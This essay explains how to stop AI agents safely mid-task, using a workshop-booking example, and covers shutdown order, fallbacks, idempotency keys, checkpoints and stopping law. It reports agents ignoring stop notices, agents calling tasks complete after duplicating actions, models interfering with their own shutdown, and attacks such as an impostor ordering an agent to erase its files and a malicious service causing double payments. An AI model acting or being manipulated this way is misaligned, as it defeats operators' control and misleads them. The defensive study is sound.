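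A better argument against leaving compensations to the model is that it may be unavailable or untrustworthy when they are needed. A compensation that exists only in the agent's context is useless after a hard stop, and an agent that has misbehaved should not be trusted to choose one. Both problems remain as models improve. A model can still draft compensations in advance, if someone checks them before the agent starts and ordinary code runs them from the journal.

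RAC does not fully do this, because it looks for a compensation only when the rollback begins. If it finds none, it assumes that the action had no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because an error would interrupt harmless actions such as printing a line of text. If the tools are classified beforehand, a harness can exempt the harmless ones by name and treat any other action without a compensation as irreversible.

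### Whether to undo or finish

Having a way back doesn't mean that taking it is the best choice. Suppose a fallback could finish moving the workshop, but with probability p it makes an error that leaves the workshop without a venue. Leaving out the planned deposit, the expected loss from finishing is p × €5,000. Finishing is cheaper than undoing when:

p < cost of undoing ÷ €5,000

After step 2, undoing is free. After step 3, it costs €600, so finishing is cheaper if p is below 12%. After step 4, it costs €800, and the threshold rises to 16%. After step 5, it costs €2,300, and only someone who no longer wants venue B has a reason to pay that. A simple script that pays the deposit might fail 1% of the time, for an expected loss of €50. A second agent working from incomplete records might fail 20% of the time, for an expected loss of €1,000, and then undoing would be cheaper after step 3 or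 step 4.

This comparison assumes that A still has the room. If it might not, the organiser can ask A first and keep the hold on B while waiting. If A refuses, the organiser can only finish, but asking has not made the organiser worse off, so the thresholds stay the same.

Estimating p is harder. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 12%, a tester would need 24 trial takeovers with no such error. Three trials without an error are still compatible with a p above 60%.

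### Cancelling venue A last

The organiser can avoid most of this problem by changing the order of the steps, so that the agent reserves B, pays the deposit and emails the attendees before it cancels A.

| After step | Original order | Cost of undoing | If nobody acts | New order | Cost of undoing | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B on hold | €0 | Workshop at A | B on hold | €0 | Workshop at A |
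| 3 | A cancelled | €600 | No venue | Deposit paid | €1,500 | Both venues booked |
| 4 | Attendees told | €800 | No venue | Attendees told | €1,700 | Both venues booked |
| 5 | Deposit paid | €2,300 | Workshop at B | A cancelled | €2,300 | Workshop at B |

Undoing the new sequence partway through costs more, because the agent commits to the deposit earlier, but the workshop always has a venue. If the agent stops after sending 17 emails, some attendees will expect A and others B, though both rooms will be available while someone sorts out the confusion.

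Which order is cheaper depends on how likely it is that nobody responds within the 24-hour deadline. Suppose the agent stops after step 3, and the user wants to go back in one case out of four. If someone always responds in time, undoing costs an average of €150 per stop in the original order and €375 in the new one. But missing the deadline in the original order costs €5,000, so the new order is cheaper once the chance of missing it exceeds about 5%. That chance could easily be higher if the agent works overnight or at weekends.

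The change also helps when a gate blocks actions it classifies as too hard to undo. If the gate blocks the deposit, the agent stops with a free hold on B and the booking at A intact. In general, the agent should secure the new arrangement before giving up the old one, and leave the step that removes the way back until last. Some tasks don't allow this. If the organiser can't afford B's deposit until A has refunded its deposit, the agent has to cancel A first, and someone needs to be available until the task is complete.

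### The reason for the stop

The sum compares costs, but it leaves out whether anyone still wants the result. The reason for the stop therefore comes first.

If the user no longer wants the task, the fallback should undo it, even when finishing would be cheaper. After step 3 of the original order, a reliable script could secure B for an expected loss of €50, but that doesn't help a user who has decided to stay at A. How much to undo depends on what the user now wants. A user who has cancelled the workshop needs the hold on B released and the attendees told, but doesn't need A rebooked for €600. When undoing is expensive, as it is after step 5, the harness should tell the user the price before paying it.

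After a crash, or when the model becomes unavailable, the harness should still finish by default. It should do so even after step 2, when undoing costs nothing, because going back would leave the user without the move they asked for. The harness can then use the sum to decide whether a fallback is good enough. If p for the available script or agent is above the threshold, the harness should look for a more reliable fallback, such as a person, and undo only if it can't find one before the hold lapses.

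When someone suspects that an attacker has compromised the agent, or that the agent has acted against its instructions, the harness should freeze the task by withdrawing the agent's access, stopping the release of held actions and preserving the journal. It shouldn't finish or undo anything automatically, because finishing could complete an attack and undoing could destroy evidence. Undoing could also make matters worse if the attacker has tampered with details that the compensation relies on, such as the account that receives a refund.

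A freeze doesn't stop outside deadlines. If the agent has already cancelled A, a person has less than 24 hours to decide whether to pay for B, rebook A or ask B to extend the hold. The designer should give that person the authority and contact details in advance.

RAC doesn't make these distinctions and rolls back everything it can when retries and alternatives fail. *Tracking State Footprints* lists as an open research question whether to roll back or let an agent repair its partial work. Tallam treats rollback as one of six ways to intervene, alongside pausing, escalating to a person, deferring an action, modifying it and narrowing the agent's permissions. The stop command should include a reason, because the harness needs it to choose among these responses. When the reason is unknown, freezing is the cautious choice.

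### When a prepared fallback goes out of date

Shavit and colleagues foresaw that prepared fallbacks would be hard to keep up to date. In their meeting example, a journal solves this problem. The script can read the journal when it runs, instead of carrying its own list of invitees, and write to everyone for whom the journal has a receipt. Any invitation still marked as pending needs to be checked first.

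Changes to the plan are harder to handle. Suppose the user moves the workshop from 12 June to 19 June after the agent has cancelled venue A. The stored compensation, "rebook A for 12 June", still correctly reverses the cancellation, but it would now book the wrong day. When the instructions change, the harness must review every open compensation as well as the remaining steps. Cordon's rules handle a related problem by checking held actions against the user's current wishes, the agent's current authority and current policy just before release. An approval covers one action, one destination and a limited period, so the agent can't use it for a revised plan. A harness could apply the same checks to compensations.

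The outside world can also change while an agent works. Atomix keeps a version number for each resource, such as an order or a file, and records that number when the agent reads the resource. If the number has changed when the task is ready to take effect, the software abandons the attempt and tries again with the new information. A journal can store version numbers with its compensations in the same way, but this detects only changes that pass through the harness. The organiser's journal would therefore not show that Venue A had let the room to someone else or raised the price.

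The harness has to check facts like these again, both at intervals during a long task and immediately before any step that relies on them. Zhu and colleagues point out that permissions and identifiers can expire as well. Some services check permission when they accept a request, and others when they carry it out, so a refund requested with a valid password may still fail if someone revokes the password an hour later. In the workshop example, just before the agent cancels A, it should confirm that B has received the deposit and that the organiser still wants to move, because after cancelling it can go back only if A still has the room.

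## Stopping the agent in practice

Saved compensations and a journal help only if the agent stops while someone can still use them. Before the agent starts, its operator has to decide what will trigger a stop, how much of the system it will halt and who may order it. The harness also needs a fixed shutdown sequence, because taking the same steps in the wrong order can lock out the fallback or leave it unclear whether a payment went through.

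### What triggers a stop

People are unreliable at noticing that something is wrong and stopping the agent. Perez notes that people lose attention when they monitor a process that rarely needs them, and that they tend to defer to automated systems even when the systems are wrong. They may fail to act even when the danger is obvious. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An agent's mistakes are harder to see, because on a screen of tool calls, cancelling the wrong booking looks much like cancelling the right one.

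Limits on spending, time or the number of actions work even when nobody is watching the agent. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommends rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. But a limit, like a gate that checks calls one at a time, can stop the agent after it has cancelled one venue and before it has booked the other. If the workshop agent may spend €3,000 and has already spent €20 on something else, the harness will let it cancel venue A and then refuse the deposit for venue B, unless the harness first checks the remaining steps against the limit. The money for rebooking A should be kept outside the agent's budget so that the fallback can still spend it.

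A third trigger is a missed heartbeat. A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows a program is still running. If several fail to arrive, a separate program can treat this as a crash and begin the shutdown. But a slow network can also delay the signals while the agent is still running, so the separate program should block the agent's access before starting a fallback. Otherwise, the agent and the fallback may act at the same time. A control server can also send the signal to the agent, which may act only while the server keeps renewing its permission. This stops an agent that has lost contact with its operator, but an outage at the control server then halts every agent, even in the middle of a task.

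An anomaly detector compares the agent's behaviour with fixed rules or with its usual pattern, and can raise an alert or pause the agent. It needs to check sequences of actions, because agents often cause harm through a series of small steps that each seem sensible. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

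The agent can also stop itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance recommends that agents, by default, stop and refer the matter to a person when they are uncertain. This is useful for ordinary confusion, but it works only if the model detects the problem and still has the instruction in its context. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that an agent on a long task may lose important constraints when the software compresses its context. The harness should therefore also include rules for when to stop the agent.

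### How far the agent gets before it stops

Suppose an agent takes one action every 4 seconds. If someone needs 100 seconds to notice a problem, decide to stop the agent and get the command to the harness, the agent takes 25 further actions in the meantime:

further actions = number of agents × delay ÷ time per action = 1 × 100 ÷ 4 = 25

With 20 agents, the total is 500. In the workshop, suppose each email is a separate action and the announcement contains the wrong address. Even if someone begins to react at the first email, 26 of the 40 attendees will have received the announcement by the time a stop takes effect.

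A faster stop button makes little difference. If noticing the problem takes 60 of the 100 seconds, deciding takes 30 and delivering the command takes 10, instant delivery prevents only two or three of the 25 actions. An automatic pause that takes effect within 4 seconds reduces the overrun to one action per agent, or 20 for the group. Only an automatic pause can use the kind of early warning that Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor gave. At one action every 4 seconds, its 3.7 steps of warning last about 15 seconds, which is ample time for software but far too little for a person who needs 100.

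The operator can also slow down just the actions that are hard to undo. If the harness holds outgoing emails in an outbox for two minutes, a stop that takes 100 seconds takes effect before the first email leaves. The harness can limit payments across the whole group of agents, so that 20 agents can't each make one payment before anyone reacts.

### False alarms and missed ones

A trigger sensitive enough to catch most problems will also stop many agents that are doing nothing wrong. Suppose one run in 1,000 goes wrong, and a detector catches 95% of bad runs but also flags 2% of good ones. It will raise about 21 alarms per 1,000 runs, and only about 4.5% of them will be real.

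Whether that justifies a stop depends on what the stop costs. Stopping is worthwhile when:

chance that the alarm is real > cost of stopping ÷ loss that stopping prevents

After step 2 of the workshop task, stopping only delays the task, so the harness can stop on any alarm. After step 3 in the original order, the agent has cancelled venue A, and stopping may leave the workshop without a venue. If there is a 10% chance that nobody responds before the hold on B lapses, the expected cost of stopping is €500. If a real alarm would mean the agent is about to pay €3,000 to a fraudster, stopping is worthwhile only when the alarm has more than about a 17% chance of being real. An alarm with a 4.5% chance is therefore not enough to justify a stop.

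With someone on call, the chance of missing the deadline might fall to 1%. That lowers the expected cost of stopping to €50 and the threshold to 1.7%, so the same alarm now justifies a stop. An organisation that can respond quickly can therefore act on much weaker evidence. It should still monitor the number of false alarms, because someone who has dismissed twenty is likely to dismiss the real one as well.

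Stopping an agent sometimes does more harm than letting it continue, even when something is wrong. An agent that controls the cooling in a cold store shouldn't just stop. The same may apply to an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases, if neither copy works until the move is finished. Agents may also help defend against an attack. OpenAI credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the intrusion in July 2026, and an order to halt every agent at Hugging Face would have removed part of that defence. For such tasks, the designer should prepare a reduced service instead of a complete stop, such as a thermostat that holds the last safe temperature.

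### How much to stop

The smallest stop blocks one kind of action. If venue B's payment page is charging customers twice, the harness can block payments while the agent continues to read and draft. This works well when a tool is faulty, but the operator first has to check whether any agent has already cancelled venue A and still needs to pay for B.

When the problem is in one task's instructions, operators should stop that agent and its sub-agents. Stopping the whole fleet makes sense when many agents share the cause, such as a faulty model update, a stolen password or a tool altered by an attacker. It also does the most damage, because it interrupts every task, each at a different point.

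Perez compares stops of this kind to halting a train, which affects other trains across the network. Agents that depend on a stopped agent may treat its silence as a failure and try again. The joint guidance describes a similar case in which a small fault makes agents repeatedly replan and pass tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. A fleet-wide stop should therefore first block actions that are hard to undo, except those a prepared fallback needs, and then bring each task to a safe state.

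An operator who doesn't yet know the cause can pause the whole fleet and then end only the runs that turn out to have the problem. In the workshop, a ten-minute pause does no harm even after step 3, because the hold on venue B lasts a day.

### Who may give the order

Many people should be able to pause an agent, but only a few should be able to restart it, because a needless pause usually just wastes some time, while a wrong restart lets the harm continue. The user who assigned the task, the operator of the harness and the person on call should all be able to pause it. Only someone who knows what the agents are doing should be able to order a hard stop for a whole fleet. Turner reports that, for higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants named individuals or groups to be responsible for an agent's activity.

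The harness has to check who is giving the order. Perez describes a stranger who used the owner's display name to get an agent to erase its files, hand over its administrator rights and shut down. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance recommends cryptographic signatures for authorised commands. Ordinary software can verify a signature before acting on a command, without relying on the model to identify the sender.

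The first person to notice a problem may have no access to the harness. An employee at venue A might phone to ask why the booking has disappeared, and whoever answers needs to know how to pause the agent or whom to call. The NCSC suggests making the activity of agents on the open internet easy for outsiders to trace, for instance by adding identifying information to outgoing communications. Hugging Face had no such information in July, so it could only defend itself.

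An outside authority can also force an agent to stop. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5 after the US government's order in June 2026. That would be enough time for the workshop agent to pay the deposit if the model's supplier warns its customers and the harness can act on the warning.

### The order of the steps

Chemical plants have long had to deal with shutdowns that are themselves dangerous. In a reactor that generates its own heat, operators typically cut off the supply of chemicals first and keep the cooling running until the reaction has died down. If they switched everything off at once, the remaining chemicals would keep reacting without cooling. Perez observes that an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Safe shutdown therefore takes trained operators who follow a set order, and the law requires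 them to shut the plant down safely.

Machine builders make a similar distinction. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines one kind of stop that cuts the power immediately and another that keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt. An agent needs both. For a controlled stop, the sequence is:

| Step | What happens | Why it comes at this point |
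|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness refuses new actions, including new sub-agents and the release of held messages | The situation stops changing while everyone else works |
| 2 | The current call finishes or times out, and the harness records the result | Cutting it off could leave a payment in doubt |
| 3 | The prepared fallback runs | It may need the agent's access and the network |
| 4 | The operator revokes the agent's credentials | Nothing legitimate needs them any longer |
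| 5 | The operator ends the agent's process | The journal is complete and stored elsewhere |
| 6 | The operator cuts the network and the link to the model | Any copy that is still running can neither act nor get new instructions from the model |

Suppose someone stops the workshop agent while it is paying the deposit. The harness blocks further calls and waits up to 30 seconds for venue B to reply. If B confirms, the harness stores the receipt, and the workshop is in a safe state. If B doesn't reply, the harness marks the payment as uncertain, and the fallback must find out what happened before it sends any money. If the operator had cut the network first, B might still have received the €3,000, but the harness would not have received the confirmation.

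Steps 2 and 3 need deadlines that the agent can't extend. When the time runs out, ordinary software should carry out the remaining steps whether or not the task has reached a safe state, and report what is unfinished. Otherwise, a tool that never responds could postpone the stop indefinitely.

If the fallback has its own credentials, the operator can revoke the agent's access as soon as the current call has finished, and the fallback can continue for as long as it needs. This is safer than letting the fallback use the agent's password, especially if it has to send 40 corrections.

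Revoking credentials doesn't always take effect immediately. The joint guidance describes a customer-service agent that continues to rely on cached authorisation decisions, which are stored results of earlier permission checks. Such an agent could keep issuing refunds after someone revoked its access. The services it uses need to check permission at every call, or at least discard stored results when a stop begins.

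If someone suspects an attack, the operator should freeze the task instead of using a fallback, and change the order of the shutdown steps. They should cut the network and revoke credentials immediately, even though this will leave the outcome of the current call uncertain. They can wait to end the process until someone has copied the agent's context, since isolation already prevents further harm and the context may help explain what happened. Turner reports that the NCSC also advises protecting the logs and, where possible, making them impossible to alter.

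Ending an agent's process may not be enough, because a copy could be running on another machine. No copy can choose a new action without access to a model, so the organisation also needs a way to cut that access. If it runs the model on its own computers, there is no outside connection to cut, so it has to stop the model's server.

### Sub-agents and instructions already in other systems

An operator can stop only the agents they know about. In its guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may start sub-agents or build long chains of delegation that operators can't always see. It recommends that operators keep a register of trusted agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not on it. It also recommends barring agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted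 it.

The harness should block new sub-agents before it stops existing ones. Otherwise, the first agent may treat a stopped sub-agent as failed and start a replacement. The harness can then let each sub-agent finish its current call, collect the results in the journal, and stop the first agent last.

Revoking the first agent's password interrupts every sub-agent that shares it, including any halfway through a payment, but sub-agents with their own passwords keep working. Short-lived permissions limit the damage from a sub-agent that nobody has found. If a permission lasts 60 seconds unless the harness renews it, a sub-agent that acts every 4 seconds can take at most 15 more actions after renewals stop.

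Instructions that the agent has already given to other systems are easier to miss, because no agent is running when they take effect. For example, an email service may be due to send an announcement tomorrow morning, or a bank may be due to make a transfer on Friday. These services accepted the instructions while the agent's password was valid, so revoking the password may not cancel them. The journal should list every scheduled action, how to cancel it, and the deadline for cancelling. The harness then cancels these actions during step 3, while it still has access, and checks that each service has confirmed the cancellation.

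Some requests can't be cancelled. If the workshop agent has asked another company's agent to arrange catering at venue B, the organiser can only send a second message withdrawing the request and hope it arrives in time. Before step 5, the operator also has to disable any program that starts work when the agent's heartbeat stops.

### Asking the model to stop

The sequence begins in the harness because a model may not stop when asked. Munirathinam (2026) tested this in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* by giving AI agents a written notice to issue no further commands, report what they had done and return control. Each agent had to check a server's health (disk space, memory, load and busiest programs) and write a summary. The notice appeared after the first or second command, either at the end of the command's output or as a separate message in the conversation.

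The agents did not stop in any of the 40 runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They issued about 2.5 further commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the task. When the notice was part of a command's output, no agent mentioned it in any of the 20 runs. Sending it as a message, which was more visible, led the agent to mention it in its closing report in all 20 runs, but only after finishing the work.

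When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the command's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Both models completed the task in all ten of their runs without a notice, so Gemini didn't simply tend to quit early.

A separate experiment used a simulated task and six models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one condition, the harness searched every tool result for the notice and ended the loop when it found one. All 120 runs stopped without another action. When the model decided whether to stop, only 28 of 120 runs (23%) stopped. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. The runs without enforcement took 195 further actions in total.

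The result of 120 out of 120 follows from the software's design. Once the software recognises the notice, the model gets no further turn and can't ignore it, so the test isn't evidence about how models behave. The test does confirm that the software works with six models' ways of calling tools, and the software didn't stop any of the 60 runs that contained no notice.

The 23% does describe behaviour, but mostly that of older models. Claude Sonnet 5 is the most recent of the six models, and several generations have followed GPT-4o. Current models may do better or worse. Rates ranged from zero to 100% within one experiment, so an operator can't assume a rate for a model that nobody has tested in the same setting. Munirathinam leaves tests with more vendors and longer tasks to future work.

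The task also made stopping unusually simple. The agent only had to read information, so stopping it could not leave anything half finished, and an agent that ran two more harmless commands may have been wrapping up rather than defying the notice. Munirathinam's proposed standard lets an agent complete the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state. After venue A is cancelled, that step might be paying a €3,000 deposit, and the experiment does not show whether a model would judge this correctly.

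Asking an agent to stop can work better before it begins a task. When a server first showed agents a notice prohibiting automated access, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 of their runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Munirathinam concludes that requests are less effective once a task is under way. That is true of the two OpenAI models, but Gemini complied more often mid-task than at the start. In a smaller test, GPT-4o ignored the server's notice in four of five runs when its instructions said that the owner had authorised the check, while GPT-4o-mini and the coding agent Claude Code still withdrew every time.

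If a harness stops whenever it finds a certain line of text, anyone who can place that line on a web page can halt every agent that uses the harness and reads the page. An attacker could halt the workshop agent just after it cancels venue A. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could use the notice to manipulate agents, and doesn't present the notice as a security measure. The harness would be safer if it accepted binding stop commands only through a signed channel, and treated a notice in a tool's output as a reason to pause and check.

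Some models have also actively interfered with their own shutdown in tests, which is a further reason to place the stop outside the model.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez examined about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Two language models from different companies independently coded each incident under a protocol he had fixed in advance. They recorded whether anything had stopped the system, who had stopped it and, if nobody had, whether it could have been stopped. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez retained, nothing stopped the system.

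This doesn't show that four out of five attempts to stop an AI system fail, because the database collects harms and would probably not include a stop that came early enough to prevent one. It also covers deepfakes and fraud, where ending the program may achieve little once the material is in circulation. Two models from different companies are less likely to share a bias than two copies of one model, but they may still make the same mistake when a news report gives little detail.

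Where a stop was possible but absent, the reason depended on the kind of harm. For informational, economic and societal harms, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and agentic systems, the technical means of stopping were mostly missing. Even so, stops were more common in more autonomous systems. An organisation that deploys agents can't rely on good rules alone, because the person with authority to stop an agent may have no technical means of doing so.

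### What laws and official guidance require

The most specific legal requirement is in the EU's AI Act. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider must build this in, and the organisation using the system must ensure that someone oversees it. Under another article, that organisation must suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or under what conditions the system may resume.

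These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. An agent that moves workshops would probably not count as high-risk.

The United States has no comparable federal rule. A member of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but according to Perez, Congress had enacted no regime for stopping AI systems by early October. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, recognises the risks of agents but doesn't say who may order a running system to halt. State laws on AI impose duties such as reporting and disclosure. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Perez finds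 no American law or order specific to AI that lets anyone halt a running system.

Security agencies go further, but their advice isn't binding. The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. It tells organisations they should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the AI process may not be enough, so they also need ways to restrict the agent's network access quickly and to interrupt its communication with the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes earlier NCSC guidance, which asks organisations to include loss of control over an agent in their incident plans.

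The NCSC's demand for an immediate halt can conflict with the AI Act's demand for a safe state. Shutting off the workshop agent after step 3 meets the NCSC's demand but not the AI Act's. To meet both, an organisation needs a hard stop that works at any moment and a fallback that can act after it.

Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

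## Finding out what was done and restarting

Before anyone restarts a stopped task, or lets a fallback work on it, they need to know which of the agent's actions took effect. The journal shows this for every action that has a receipt. The difficult entries are those still marked pending, where the harness sent a request and got back an error or nothing.

### Why an error or a timeout proves little

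A timeout shows only that the harness stopped waiting. The request may have been lost on the way, so nothing happened. The outside system may have acted on it, and only the reply was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue and take effect minutes later. The timeout looks the same in all three cases. An error message can be just as uninformative, because a server may record a payment and then fail while preparing its reply. Some errors do show that the request wasn't carried out, such as a notice that the service is temporarily rejecting all requests.

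Whoever reads the journal can sort the actions by what the evidence supports:

| Outcome | Evidence that settles it | What the harness may do |
|---|---|---|
| Done | A receipt for the completed action, or an entry in the outside system's ledger | Continue |
| Not done | A clear rejection, or no entry in the ledger once earlier requests can no longer take effect | Send the request again |
| Partly done | A ledger that lists the individual items | Send only the missing items |
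| Unknown | None so far | Query, wait or ask a person |

Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. A receipt may confirm only that a bank accepted a transfer order, and the bank can still reject the order an hour later. A status query reports on one request, while a ledger lists what the outside system has recorded, but both can lag behind events. Zhu and colleagues also distinguish an accurate answer from a final one. Even if a query at 14:02 correctly finds no payment, a delayed request can still go through at 14:03.

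The agent's own report doesn't establish what was done. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, most of them with a fault added. In 90% of the runs where an agent had carried out an action twice, it reported the task as complete.

### The deposit that timed out

Suppose the workshop agent, following the original order of steps, has cancelled venue A and emailed the attendees. It then sends venue B the €3,000 deposit, and the call times out. A blind retry may bring the total paid to €6,000, and giving up may leave the workshop without a venue. Let q be the probability that the original payment went through or still will, and assume that nobody refunds a duplicate. The expected losses are:

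blind retry: q × €3,000

giving up: (1 − q) × €5,000

At q = 50%, retrying costs €1,500 on average and giving up costs €2,500. Retrying has the lower average cost as long as q is below 62.5%, but the harness doesn't need to guess if B keeps a ledger it can query.

If the ledger shows the €3,000, the harness stores that entry as the receipt, and the workshop is in a safe state. If it doesn't, the payment might still be processing. Suppose the payment service discards any request that it hasn't carried out within ten minutes, and B's ledger runs up to two minutes behind. If the €3,000 still isn't in the ledger twelve minutes after the original request, the payment failed, and the harness can safely send it again. The hold lasts 24 hours, so the harness has plenty of time to wait. If the payment service doesn't guarantee such a limit, a person should call B or ask the service to cancel the original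 request.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique label that the harness attaches to a request so that it can retry safely without first finding out whether the original was carried out. When the receiver carries out a request, it saves the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the receiver returns the saved result without repeating the action. The harness can therefore resend the deposit until it gets an answer. If the original is still on its way, the receiver makes the payment when the first copy arrives and does not repeat it for the second.

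This works only if the receiver supports it; a payment page that ignores the key will take the money twice. Keys also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for business software that agents use, keeps them for 24 hours by default, so an agent that stops on Friday and restarts on Monday has lost this protection. The design computes each key from selected fields of the request. If those fields include a free-text description, "Workshop deposit" and "Deposit for venue B" produce different keys, and the receiver treats them as separate payments. But if the key uses only the payee and the amount, the receiver may discard a second payment that the organiser wants to make.

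Li's tests show how much preventing duplicates depends on the receiver. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, the six most capable models nearly always checked before resending, and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. The rate rose to 8% when they got a misleading error message instead of no reply. When the request was still in flight, they checked, found nothing and resent it, which led to duplicates in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did best, with duplicates in 25%. When the network delivered a successful request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agents saw no error and had no reason to check.

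Better models can't fully solve this. Li proves that if an agent always resends a lost request within some time T, it will also duplicate any request that takes effect later than T plus the ledger's lag, because until then a delayed request looks the same to the agent as a lost one. The agent can avoid duplicates by waiting, but only if it knows how long a request can stay in flight. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds plus the service's lag completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour raised the figure to only 84%.

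Left to themselves, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending an in-flight request still produced a duplicate. This result partly reflects the delays Li chose. If an email leaves 90 seconds late and takes another 120 seconds to appear in the sent folder, an agent that checks after two minutes can't find it.

When Li changed the services to accept a key for every non-idempotent action, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Most agents used the keys without further instruction. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the original request without a key or had changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". None of the 432 late-request retries with the original key produced a duplicate. The harness should therefore choose the key, save it in the journal before the call, and attach it to every retry, whatever the model supplies.

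Some software libraries resend failed requests automatically, without informing the model. When Li simulated such a library, the share of runs completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. An unreliable way to check whether an action succeeded can also be worse than none. Under faults that left the outcome unclear, the capable models duplicated 28% to 31% of the non-idempotent actions whose results they could look up, but only 13% of those they couldn't, because then they usually asked a person. That person was simulated and always knew the answer, which a real person may not.

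A retry that works may still have been a mistake, so a designer who looks only at final results would reward lucky guesses. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of GPT models, therefore replays each decision against every hidden outcome that fits what the model could see.

### Choosing the next step when several things are unclear

Waiting for one answer can use up the time needed for another step. Zhu and colleagues designed a method for choosing what to do next when some outcomes are unknown:

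1. The software lists every state of the world that fits the evidence so far.
2. For each available action (querying, writing, waiting, compensating or handing over to a person), it works out the consequences in every one of those states, including the effects of requests still in flight. It rules out any action that would add a violation, such as a duplicate payment, in even one state, however unlikely.
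3. Among the remaining actions, it chooses the one with the best chance of a completion it can prove, then the one that makes the most progress, then the cheapest. It looks up to six decisions ahead.
4. After acting, it removes the states that the new evidence contradicts, and repeats the process. It declares the task complete only if the goal is met in every remaining state and no late effect can undo it.

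In the deposit example, the payment may have gone through, failed or still be in progress. Without a key, the software can't safely resend it, because that would pay twice if the first payment had gone through or was still in progress. The software can query the ledger, but even if the ledger is up to date and shows no payment, the payment may still be in progress, so resending is too risky. If the ledger still shows no payment after the time limit has passed, the payment has failed and the software can send it again.

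Zhu and colleagues tried the method on all 37 variants of 20 simulated tasks, and it safely completed 28 with proof. Three simpler sets of rules that used the same safety check also completed 28, including one that gave priority to informative queries. Looking ahead saved 4 of 192 units in simulated fees compared with one of these rule sets, but took about 9.5 seconds of computing in total instead of 0.14. The simpler rules are probably enough for a designer. The method handed six of the nine unfinished variants to a person. In one variant, the action had succeeded but the service offered no way to confirm it, so the software correctly left the outcome as unknown.

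The safety check mattered more when language models chose the actions. In Zhu and colleagues' test, it rejected 317 of the 399 actions that models proposed without a planner's advice, and 123 of the 272 they proposed with it. Without the check, many of the rejected actions would have been carried out. Both models tested, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, were small, and stronger ones would probably do better.

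### Restoring a checkpoint

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier point after a crash or a mistake. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. If the harness restores the workshop agent to just before step 3, the agent will cancel venue A again, which has no effect. It will then send 40 people a second announcement and pay a second deposit.

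Keys that identify each transaction may not stop a restarted agent from paying twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that generates a random reference number and uses it to send $500 to a man named Bob. The agent then contacts a service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it generates a new reference number and pays again, and the bank treats the payments as separate transactions. Bob can repeat the attack for another $500.

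Conventional software would have sent an identical request, and the bank would have recognised it as a duplicate. A language model writes the request again, and small rounding differences in the processors can change its wording even at the least random setting. Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. The experiment was small and used a single model, but users of 12 agent frameworks have reported related problems, including repeated emails and charges. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long tasks, cites a separate security analysis that produced a double payment in a similar way.

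A restored checkpoint can also bring back an approval the agent has already used. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, a manager gives an agent single-use permission to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the permission and tells it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only whether the permission was genuine. Every attempt failed when the server also kept a list of used permissions.

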